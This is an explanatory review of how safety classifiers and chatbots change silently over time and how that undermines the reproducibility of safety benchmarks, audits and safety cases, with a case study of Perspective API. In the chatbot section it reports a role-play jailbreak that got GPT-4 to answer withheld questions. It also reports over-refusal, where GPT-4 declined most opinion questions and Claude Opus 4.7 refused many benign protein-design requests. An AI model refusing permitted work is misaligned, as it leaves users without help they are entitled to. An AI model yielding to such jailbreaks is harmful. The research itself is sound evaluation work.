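# Silent version drift in safety classifiers and the reproducibility of safety claims

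## What safety classifiers do, and how a deployed one can change without notice

A safety classifier is a model that labels text or images as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots and other AI services use classifiers to check the requests their main models receive and the answers they produce, for example to catch a request for weapons instructions or an answer that encourages self-harm. Researchers also run thousands of model answers through a classifier and report the share it marks as harmful. Public claims about the safety of AI systems rely on both uses.

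The owner of a classifier can usually retrain it, adjust it or switch it off without renaming the service it belongs to. Version drift is change over time in what a provider serves under the same name, and it is silent when the provider does not disclose it. Drift matters for reproducibility because a safety claim rests on a test of a particular system on a particular day, and nobody can repeat that test once the system is gone.

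### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

OpenAI's free moderation service for software developers illustrates how a safety classifier works. A developer sends text, an image or both, and the service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, including harassment, self-harm and violence. A higher score means more confidence that the content belongs in the category. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. The service also returns a yes-or-no field called "flagged". OpenAI wrote in its September 2024 launch announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, that it had calibrated the scores, meaning that a score should reflect how likely the content is to match the category.

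To turn a classifier's score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which content counts as harmful. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) presents a safety filter for language models that work in Bangla. Let *s* be the classifier's estimate of the probability that a request is unsafe, and let *q* be its uncertainty, defined as one minus the probability of the label it rates most likely. The filter refuses the request if *s* is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the request for review if *q* is at least 0.45 and lets it through if not. The paper's experiments use these settings, but a second profile, intended for deployment, refuses requests when *s* is at least 0.35 and so catches more unsafe ones. A request with a score of 0.40 would be refused under the second profile but not the first, even though both use the same classifier.

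Any threshold produces both false positives, where the classifier flags harmless content, and false negatives, where it passes harmful content. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that do this screening, notes that a high false positive rate blocks safe content and worsens the service for ordinary users, while a high false negative rate exposes users to unsafe content. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 requests, 100 of which are actually harmful.

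| Threshold | Outcome | Harmful requests (100) | Harmless requests (900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Flagged | 80 | 18 (false positives) |
| 0.50 | Passed | 20 (false negatives) | 882 |
| 0.35 | Flagged | 90 | 45 (false positives) |
| 0.35 | Passed | 10 (false negatives) | 855 |

Lowering the threshold halves the false negative rate, from 20% to 10%, and raises the false positive rate from 2% to 5%. Because harmless requests are much more common, stopping ten more harmful requests means refusing 27 more harmless ones. An operator can make this change by editing one number. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), which presents a detector for models that handle images as well as text, states that the operating point can move without retraining the detector or the model behind it.

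### Guard classifiers and scoring classifiers

A guard classifier runs inside a live service. It may block a request or an answer, log it for later inspection, or send the request to a fallback, which is a different and usually weaker model. A scoring classifier grades another model's outputs in research or testing. Researchers have often used Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, as a scoring classifier.

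Suppose the guard classifier threshold in the table drops from 0.50 to 0.35, so that half as many harmful requests reach the model. The system has changed since a tester reported 20 successes out of 100 last month, but that report was correct for the system tested.

Now suppose the same drop happens in a scoring classifier, and that the 1,000 items are answers from a model under test. If *p* is the true share of harmful answers, the share that the researchers will report is

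*p* × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate.

With *p* at 10%, the formula gives 9.8% before the change and 13.5% after it. The model has not altered by a single answer. Anyone who set the two reports side by side would nonetheless conclude that it had become more than a third worse. (The first figure lands so near the truth only because 20 misses and 18 false alarms almost cancel out, which is luck.)

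So drift in a guard changes the system being studied, while drift in a scoring classifier changes how that system's answers are measured. Researchers who kept the original answers can correct for scoring drift by grading the old and new answers with the same version of the classifier. If the guard has changed, stored answers don't help because they came from the earlier system, and researchers can only query the service again. If both may have changed between two tests, researchers cannot separate the effects with a simple before-and-after comparison.

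### The layers of a deployed service

An AI product has several components, though users see it as one thing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes that a provider can make after release into three layers. The model layer consists of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Weights change through further training, distillation (training one model to imitate another) or quantization (storing the numbers at lower precision to reduce cost). The system layer includes the safety classifiers, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message), document retrieval, the tools that the model may call, and the routing rules that determine which model handles a request. The third layer consists of the channels through which people reach the service. A company's chatbot and its application programming interface (API),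 the channel for other companies' software, may behave differently under the same model name, and a chatbot may switch models partway through a session.

Model names mostly identify the first layer. A snapshot name always refers to one fixed version, while the provider can point an alias to a new snapshot at any time. Safety classifiers have both kinds of name, and OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page, for example, lists the snapshot `omni-moderation-2024-09-26` and the alias `omni-moderation-latest`. OpenAI tells developers that it plans to continuously upgrade the model behind its moderation service, and that policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". A threshold of 0.43 that suited one version may be too high or too low for the next.

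An identifier's format doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's developer page *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is a snapshot. Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two.

Even a true snapshot does not hold the whole system constant. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model identifier stay constant for as long as the identifier exists. It also tells developers that the surrounding infrastructure can change, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next word from the model's probabilities). Anthropic advises developers who notice odd behaviour from a previously stable identifier to suspect an infrastructure update first.

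Anthropic describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor, which is plausible for the average request. But a guard classifier normally intervenes in a small share of traffic, so a change to it could leave nearly every conversation unaffected and still reverse the outcome for the requests that make up a safety test. This can happen even when a customer specifies a model snapshot, because the snapshot fixes the weights but not the classifier.

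### Silent updates and the grades of disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent when a provider changes a deployed system without telling the public and the change materially affects users' experience. They explicitly include undisclosed changes to a safety classifier or routing policy, even if the weights are unchanged. For scoring, they use a stricter definition that treats a change as silent unless the provider publicly links it to a specific named version and an effective date.

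Whether an update is silent depends on what outsiders can find out, so a company that keeps complete internal records of its thresholds can still make silent updates, even without intending to hide anything. The weakest part of the definition is the word "material", because outsiders can't tell whether a given change matters. Moving a threshold from 0.43 to 0.42 may make no difference to anyone, or it may matter a great deal if many harmful requests score between those values.

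Many changes in large providers' changelogs fall between full disclosure and silence. A change is announced and versioned when the provider publishes it and gives the result a new identifier. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists one such change on 29 September 2026, the release of GPT-6.1 Sol as `gpt-6.1-sol`. Anyone who had tested `gpt-6-sol` could tell from the new name that the old results did not cover the new model.

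Four days earlier, OpenAI had fixed an image-encoding fault that made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at handling pictures. The fix came three days after the models' release. OpenAI announced it but gave it no version identifier, and both models kept their names. The company recommended that developers who work with images rerun their evaluations. That is good practice, but readers of research could still be misled. If two papers each reported an image test of `gpt-6-sol`, one from 24 September and one from 26 September, readers could tell only from the dates that the tests covered different systems. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant, in ChatGPT and in the API, under its existing name. It pointed the alias `chat-latest` at a new model in June, August, October and November 2026, each time with a dated notice but no identifier for the new model.

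Abraham and Bucknall's scoring definition, read strictly, might count some of these unversioned updates as silent, because they have no new version name. It seems more useful to keep the two separate. A careful researcher can work around an unversioned update by recording the date of every test and checking the changelog. That precaution doesn't help with a silent update, which outsiders learn about only if they detect it in the service's behaviour or the developer discloses it later.

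### Drift, shift and chance

A service can also behave differently without anyone changing it, because users start to send different requests. This is called input shift. At the 0.50 threshold in the table, doubling the share of harmful requests from 10% to 20% raises the number flagged from 98 to 176 per 1,000 requests. On a chart of daily flags, that increase would look just like the effect of a stricter classifier.

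To tell classifier drift from input shift, a tester can send a fixed set of inputs at both dates. If the scores match, the classifier has probably not changed. The fixed set cannot reveal input shift, because it contains none of the new material. For example, OpenAI published *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) in June 2026, but its evaluations date from the snapshot's release in September 2024, and the company cautions that they do not cover more recent datasets. They therefore do not show how well the classifier, even if unchanged, handles what people write two years later.

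Language models generally choose their words partly at random, so the same snapshot can also give different answers to the same request. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, therefore propose that researchers run a task many times and compare the centre and spread of the results. On that view, a single changed answer is not evidence of an update.

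Scientists disagree on what to call the different ways of obtaining a result again. *KheOps* (2023) reprints the terminology of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Under these definitions, a result is repeatable if the same team can obtain it again with the same setup, reproducible if a different team can obtain it with the same setup (in computing, the original authors' own materials), and replicable if a different team can obtain it with a different setup, developed independently. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the last two terms to match usage in other sciences. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, writing for political scientists, still use "replicability" for obtaining the same results from the same data, code and model.

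Drift is hard to classify under this scheme. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) points out that repeating a study on a commercial model that has since changed satisfies neither of the ACM's last two definitions. The setup is no longer the same, but nobody deliberately built a different one. Silent drift also affects repeatability, since a team may fail to obtain its own result again while believing it has changed nothing. The ACM's wording also requires "the same measuring system", and when a study grades answers with a hosted classifier, that classifier is the measuring system.

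### What audits, regression tests and safety cases take for granted

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a qualified party's examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, carried out to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Anyone who relies on the audit report assumes that the system in use is still close enough to the one the auditors examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as models, the software around them or users' habits change. They want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions fail, which works only if somebody learns that they have failed.

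A regression test is a fixed set of cases that engineers rerun after a change to see whether anything has become worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite that runs whenever the model version, prompt templates, retrieval ranking or underlying documents change. Each run uses the same oracles, which decide whether a case passes or fails. The proposal assumes that engineers know when something has changed, since otherwise the suite would not run. It also assumes that the oracle stays the same, which may not be true of a hosted scoring classifier. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) had already argued in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that silently updated model APIs call for a different kind of regression testing, partly because of the randomness of the answers and the sensitivity of models to small changes in prompt wording.

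A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to fields such as aviation, where engineers freeze the software once it has passed certification. The argument depends on the configuration it describes staying the same. Lee and colleagues observe that the owner of an AI application often cannot guarantee this, because the application depends on a model that another company may update without notice.

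To rely on an old audit, test or safety case, a reader needs to confirm that the system it evaluated is the one now in service. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "chain of custody" for an externally checkable link between a published evaluation and what users receive. For a service with a guard, establishing that link would require matching the weights, the system prompt and the configuration of the classifier, including its threshold, as well as the model identifier.

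## Rescoring the same text with the same classifier: Perspective API and other commercial services

Drift in a scoring classifier is easiest to prove when someone has kept a set of texts and their original scores. Anyone can then rescore the texts with the same service, and any difference must come from the service. Researchers have done this on a large scale with Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer, which for most of a decade was the closest thing the field had to a standard tool.

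### How a comment filter became a research instrument

Jigsaw, a Google unit, launched Perspective in 2017 to help publishers and platforms moderate online discussion. By February 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). A user sends a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for attributes such as threat, insult and profanity. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a conversation.

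Researchers soon put the service to other uses. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, another 50 to measure the tone of online debate, and 29 to remove toxic text from training data. Most of the rest compared it with other classifiers.

The service was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. Hartmann and colleagues also point to a network effect. Once many papers reported Perspective scores, new papers had to report them too for their results to be comparable. Two widely used benchmarks reinforced this practice. RealToxicityPrompts, from 2020, tests how readily a language model produces toxic text. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a public ranking that began in November 2022, to which its organisers kept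 adding models.

Comparability was a good reason to use Perspective only while the classifier stayed the same, but Jigsaw changed it over time. Jigsaw announced some model updates in an online group, but told users that it could not announce them all and that scores might change without notice.

### The same prompts in 2020 and 2023

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measured how those changes had affected published results. It began with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. The dataset splits each sentence into a prompt and a continuation and includes a Perspective score for each part. To test a language model, researchers give it the prompts and score its continuations with Perspective.

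The dataset's scores date from before September 2020. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same text to Perspective and again counted scores above 0.5 as toxic. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues report the net fall as 49%, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the counts work out to 46%. The average prompt score dropped from 0.29 to 0.19.

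The creators had spread the full sentences evenly over the scale. By 2023 the spread was far from even.

| Toxicity score | Sentences, 2020 | Sentences, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | about 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | about 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The most toxic group had shrunk by nearly four fifths. Scores for the other attributes also changed, most for threat and least for flirtation. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because a classifier like this one, unlike a chatbot, normally returns the same score for the same text.

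In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the stored answers of all 37 models in its toxicity test. On HELM's main measure, the fraction of answers that Perspective marks as toxic, 13 models received a different value and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 improved most, with its toxic fraction falling from 0.107 to 0.090, which lifted it from 35th place to 23rd. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 0.101 but dropped three places because other models overtook it.

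The jump of twelve places is less dramatic than it sounds because scores in the middle of the table were close together. After rescoring, the models in 20th and 34th place were only 0.015 apart, so a small change in the classifier could move a model past a dozen others. The rankings of the least toxic models changed little, so someone who used HELM to pick one of the safest models would probably have chosen well with either set of scores. But a mid-table ranking cited as evidence that one company's model was safer than another's would have depended on when the text was scored.

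The third part of the study covered methods for making language models less toxic, including UDDIA, which had appeared only a few months earlier. UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts. Rescoring the same continuations lowered it from 33.2% to 23.6%. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain so large a difference.

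### Why mixed scores flatter a new method

A paper on a new method usually compares it with older ones. Rerunning all the older methods takes a lot of resources, so researchers often copy those scores from earlier papers and run the current classifier only on the new method's output. The UDDIA paper, for instance, took its baseline results from a 2021 paper. If the classifier has become more lenient in the meantime, only the new method's scores benefit.

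The size of the effect follows from the formula in the previous section, which is easier to use here in terms of sensitivity, the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of harmless answers that it passes:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are harmful, and that an update changes the classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 80% and its specificity from 95% to 99%. For 1,000 answers, these invented figures give the following results.

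| Classifier | Harmful answers flagged (of 100) | Harmless answers flagged (of 900) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90 | 45 | 13.5% |
| After the update | 80 | 9 | 8.9% |

The measured rate falls by a third although the tested model has not changed. If the first row were an old method's published result and the second a new method's result from this year, the new method would appear to remove a third of the harmful output while removing none. Even a method that was a good deal worse, with a true rate of 15%, would score just under 13% on the updated classifier and would still seem to beat the old method's 13.5%.

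Scoring both methods with one version removes most of this problem. Subtract the formula for one method from the formula for the other, and the result is:

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The factor in brackets is 0.85 before the update and 0.79 after it. A true gap of 5 percentage points is therefore measured as 4.25 points before the update and 3.95 points after it, so the better method still ranks higher under either version. Pozzobon and colleagues accordingly advise always rescoring earlier text and, if the text is unavailable, assuming that old results can't be safely compared.

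But the subtraction works only if the classifier makes errors at the same rates on both methods' text, which is doubtful. One model's harmless answers may contain more of the words that used to trigger false alarms, so its score would improve more when an update removes those false alarms. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored six systems together, the gaps between them did not all change in proportion. On expected maximum toxicity, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the others than in its published comparison, and an older method, DAPT, looked less toxic. The UDDIA result is what one would expect if baseline scores reused from earlier work had made it look better in that comparison, although uneven errors could produce the same pattern.

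A single result can also mix old and new scores. Papers that use RealToxicityPrompts report toxicity separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and researchers commonly kept the 2020 prompt labels while scoring the continuations with the current service. Pozzobon and colleagues compared this practice with rescoring the prompts as well, and found that the old labels made models look less toxic, particularly on toxic prompts.

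A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's continuations average 0.7 after 11,000 harsh prompts, 0.5 after 10,000 middling ones and 0.3 after 77,000 mild ones. Under the 2020 labels, the middling prompts are toxic, so the toxic group averages 0.60 and the non-toxic group 0.30. Under the 2023 labels, the middling prompts are non-toxic, and the averages become 0.70 and 0.32. Both groups look worse, although the continuations have not changed.

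### Dating the change and correcting for it

Pozzobon and colleagues could show that Perspective had changed between two dates, but not exactly when or how many times. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) estimated how common toxic comments were on news topics on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube for each week of 2022. They found that Perspective had changed significantly in May, and that both its scores and the resulting estimates were lower afterwards. If some of the scoring for HELM and UDDIA was done before that update, it might account for much of what Pozzobon and colleagues saw, though there may also have been other updates.

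Wu and Resnick were able to correct for the change by calibrating Perspective's scores. They paid people to label a sample of comments, then used the labels to work out what share of comments at each score was toxic. After calibration, the old and new versions gave similar estimates.

A simpler correction, based on the formula above, shows why human labels help. Solved for the true rate, the formula reads:

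true rate = (measured rate − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Correcting the old classifier's 13.5% and the new one's 8.9% for their respective error rates gives 10% in both cases. The error rates are estimated from human labels. Each version needs its own calibration, so researchers must know when the version changes. Wu and Resnick's method extrapolates from labels in one period to later periods, and part of its mathematical justification rests on the explicit assumption that the classifier stays the same. A silent update midway through a study would make that assumption false, and the researchers would go on applying the old version's correction to the new version's output.

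### Retraining as correction

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain Perspective, whose first version made some embarrassing mistakes. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) documents one group of them by comparing the first and fifth versions of the toxicity classifier. The first version handled text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" badly. After Jigsaw worked to reduce this bias, the fifth version treated different groups more evenly.

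False alarms remained common. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants judged comments that Perspective had also scored. When Perspective rated a comment as 90% likely to be toxic, participants agreed only 45% of the time.

Many of the changes in classification by 2023 look like corrections of this kind. Pozzobon and colleagues list the prompts whose scores changed most. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and a statement that arthropods are invertebrates fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores for prompts full of obscenities that the old version had missed rose from below 0.3 to above 0.5. These are extreme cases, and Pozzobon and colleagues did not have people label a random sample of the 10,000 prompts. The share of genuine corrections is therefore unknown, though the earlier rate of false alarms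 suggests that it was large.

The language of online abuse also changes, so classifiers need updating. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model Jigsaw built for this purpose. People mix languages within a sentence and use misspellings and emoji to get around filters. The new model processes text byte by byte instead of using a fixed vocabulary of words or fragments, so unfamiliar spellings are less likely to cause errors. On comments in twelve languages from the service's own traffic, the larger version of the model averaged 0.919 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.840 for a strong multilingual alternative.

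The gain over the existing Perspective on English comments was slight, from 0.974 to 0.977. RealToxicityPrompts is in English, so better judgement may explain only part of the fall in its scores, and a shift in the scale could explain the rest. (The paper came out three months before the change that Wu and Resnick noticed. That timing would fit a rollout of the new model, but does not prove one.)

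Results from an updated classifier cannot be compared with results from the old version, even when the update is a clear improvement. In the invented example above, the updated classifier makes 29 errors per 1,000 answers where the old one made 55, and its measured rate is closer to the true 10%, so it is better for estimating how much harmful text a model produces today. However, it misses 20 harmful answers where the old one missed 10, which would matter more if the classifier were used as a guard.

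Freezing a classifier also has a drawback, since a benchmark tied to the 2020 version of Perspective would keep penalising models for mentioning an Indonesian football club. Researchers need the old version to compare new results with earlier ones and the current version to get the best estimate of toxicity, but Perspective let them call only the current one.

A provider can at least report which version produced a score. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, did this a decade ago with ORES, a service that estimated whether an edit to an article was damaging. Wikimedia's *New models coming to ORES notes August 19th 2016* (2016) told users about a coming retraining and showed that it changed one edit's estimated probability of damage from 0.286 under version 0.1.1 to 0.180 under version 0.1.2. ORES returned the version number with every score, so anyone who stored the full response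 could still tell years later which version had produced it.

### The shutdown and the archive

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. Jigsaw cites progress in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to another service. After that date, nobody will be able to rescore text with Perspective. Researchers will therefore be unable to compare new models' Perspective scores with those of older models, and readers will be unable to check published scores.

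Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective between 22 May and 28 August 2026, and have released an archive of the scores for 5.9 million snippets of text. It includes a third set of scores for RealToxicityPrompts, after those from 2020 and 2023. Perspective doesn't return a version number, so each record gives the time of the query instead. If Jigsaw updated the service during that period, the archive contains scores from two versions without showing where the change occurred. The team also scored separate public copies of two German-language datasets, about 13,000 texts in all. Comparing the copies' scores might reveal such a change if they were scored on different dates.

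Researchers can compare any successor's scores with the fixed set in the archive, but they cannot use the archive to rerun the 2020 classifier or to score a sentence that nobody submitted in time.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* is a position paper. Its evidence that retraining altered results comes from Pozzobon and colleagues, so it is not a second measurement. It also describes how much research depended on the service and lists ten requirements for a replacement. One is that every evaluation should record the model, dataset and metric it used and name a version that others can cite. Hartmann and colleagues also want open weights, which would let anyone keep a copy of the exact classifier, and regular audits with a public account of what the maintainers changed in response.

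They cite lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source framework for testing language models, as a working example of versioning. Its contributors raise a test's version number whenever they make a change that leaves its scores no longer comparable with earlier ones, and they record the date and the reason.

Open weights alone would not be enough, because guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take their definition of harm from a written prompt. Rewording that prompt changes the classifier even if the weights stay the same. Hartmann and colleagues observe that researchers version their prompts no more carefully than companies versioned their models.

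### Other commercial services

Perspective was not unusual for its time. For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) sent the same test sets to services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and other companies at two or three dates between 2020 and 2022, and collected 1,761,417 predictions. The services recognised spoken commands, facial expressions, the sentiment of reviews, objects and writing in images, and names in text, but none was a safety classifier. The results are now mainly a historical record of how companies treated hosted classifiers in those years.

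Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset. Some services did not change at all. Baidu's sentiment classifier, for example, gave identical labels throughout.

Much of the change did not show up in accuracy figures. On a set of 25,000 film reviews, Amazon's sentiment service changed about 10% of its labels, but its accuracy fell by only about 1 percentage point. With only two possible labels, every changed label either corrects an error or creates one. The update therefore corrected the labels of about 4.5% of the reviews and introduced errors in about 5.5%, or some 1,400 reviews.

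Confidence scores could change even when the labels did not. Between 2020 and 2021, the accuracy of Microsoft's speech service dropped slightly on a set of spoken digits, but its confidence scores rose by about 32 percentage points on the recordings where its answer stayed the same. Chen and colleagues describe a customer who accepts answers above 90% confidence and sends the rest to a person. After a shift like Microsoft's, far fewer cases would reach the person than the customer had planned.

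The same problem affects thresholds on today's moderation services. When OpenAI introduced its current moderation model in September 2024, it built the classifier on a new base model, GPT-4o, and recalibrated the scores. The kind of recalibration that OpenAI warns about in its guide has therefore already happened once.

As of November 2026, the code samples in OpenAI's guide for ordinary moderation all request the alias `omni-moderation-latest`, including those for an option that returns moderation scores together with a generated answer. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI moderation guardrail* describes a tool that also uses the alias by default and blocks a text if any category score exceeds 0.5. Users can change the threshold and can request a dated snapshot instead of the alias.

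OpenAI lists a dated snapshot, so Hartmann and colleagues go too far when they criticise its service for offering only a single alias behind which the model may change. A researcher who requests the snapshot by name can repeat a measurement for as long as OpenAI keeps it running.

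## Repeating the same questions to the same chatbot months apart

Chatbots are harder to check for drift than toxicity classifiers because their answers vary from run to run and somebody has to decide whether each answer counts as a refusal. Since 2023, researchers have put the same sets of questions to chatbots on different dates or to successive versions. They have found large differences in safety behaviour, though often between versions with different names.

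### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

Lingjiao Chen, who led the HAPI study of commercial classifiers, turned to chatbots a year later. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. Both models are long out of date, so the results are historical.

The revised version of the paper covers eight tasks. The team kept the default system prompt and set the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to a low 0.1. The table gives the most relevant results.

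| Test | Questions | Measure | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Answered directly | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |
| The same, with a jailbreak | 100 | Answered directly | 78% to 31% | 100% to 96% |
| Prime or composite number | 1,000 | Correct | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Easy programming problems | 50 | Code passes tests as returned | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |

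The other tasks were a second arithmetic test, an opinion poll, a medical licensing exam, visual puzzles and questions that required several Wikipedia look-ups. Changes on these tasks ranged from slight to very large. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%.

The sensitive questions were requests that a chatbot is not supposed to answer directly. The team labelled every response by hand, so no scoring classifier could have drifted between the two rounds. GPT-4's fall from 21% to 5% on 100 questions is too large to attribute to chance, but GPT-3.5's rise from 2% to 8% is only six questions and could well be chance.

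A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The study used the jailbreak with the most votes in a public collection. It asked the model to play an amoral character in a story. GPT-4 became much more resistant to it between March and June, while GPT-3.5 hardly changed. Because the prompt was well known, OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 against it specifically, so the result is weak evidence of resistance to other jailbreaks.

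The style of refusals changed too. GPT-4's average response to the sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. In the paper's example, the March version explained its refusal in a paragraph, while the June version gave a one-line apology. A program that recognises refusals by stock phrases might have caught more of the June refusals than the March ones, and so reported a change even if GPT-4 had refused the same share of questions both times.

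Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably given GPT-4 a stronger safety layer. The answers alone can't confirm this, because retrained weights and a stricter guard classifier would both produce more refusals. The answers also don't show that GPT-4 had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its response rate on 1,506 opinion-poll questions fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, so it had also stopped answering most of these merely subjective questions.

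### A change in behaviour or a loss of ability

The first version of the paper, from July 2023, became famous for its mathematics results. It had only four tasks, and its mathematics test used 500 numbers, all of them prime. Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-4's accuracy on this test had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's had risen from 7.4% to 86.8%. Some news outlets declared that ChatGPT was getting stupider. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, one of the three researchers, said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

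Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability. Capability is what a model can do with the right prompt, and behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. On their account, a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is long and expensive and which companies don't repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and can bring out or suppress capabilities.

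They ran the number test on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes and with no factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that the number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. All four versions mostly guessed instead of testing the number. The March GPT-4, for example, would list the possible divisors and then assert, without checking, that none of them worked. Because the correct answer in the original test was always "prime", a change in the default answer looked like a collapse in ability.

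The revised paper added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and accuracy on this balanced test fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version called nearly 99% of all the numbers composite. Most random composites are easy to identify, since about two thirds of those in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on such a test. The March version did recognise numbers divisible by 2 or 5, so its score is roughly what this strategy would produce.

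The finding that still holds is that GPT-4 changed in how it followed instructions. Asking it to think step by step raised its accuracy by 24 percentage points in March but made almost no difference in June, when it skipped the steps and gave only an answer. Without that request, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the ignored instruction.

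The programming prompt asked for code only, but the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the test penalised this extra text without assessing whether the code itself was correct. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and found that GPT-4's success rate had risen from 52% to 70% by June. A product that ran the answers automatically would still have broken, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such drift does real damage even when the model's underlying abilities are intact.

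Their critique doesn't undermine the refusal results, because refusing is a behaviour, but it limits what anyone can infer from them. The June version of GPT-4 answered 5% of the sensitive questions when asked plainly and 31% with the jailbreak, so it could still produce some of what it normally withheld. Any round of fine-tuning could therefore invalidate a safety claim based on refusals. A claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability should hold up better, provided that the test for that ability didn't count refusals as inability.

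The study is also weaker evidence of silent drift than its title suggests, because it compared dated snapshots that OpenAI offered through its API under separate names. It shows how far two versions can differ but provides no evidence that a pinned snapshot changed. The team reran two snapshots to measure chance variation. On the opinion poll, GPT-3.5's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot, compared with 27% between the two snapshots.

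### Later comparisons of named versions

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 follow the same logic. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests for help with computational protein design. The requests come in sets of three, each set describing the same kind of task for a benign, a borderline and a potentially dangerous protein. Each model answered every request five times, and a fixed panel of other language models graded the answers.

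Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were statistically indistinguishable. Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that 4.6 had answered and answered none that 4.6 had refused. Its refusal rate on benign requests rose from 32.9% to 76.6%, but it was no better at identifying dangerous requests, so biologists who upgraded got a worse model.

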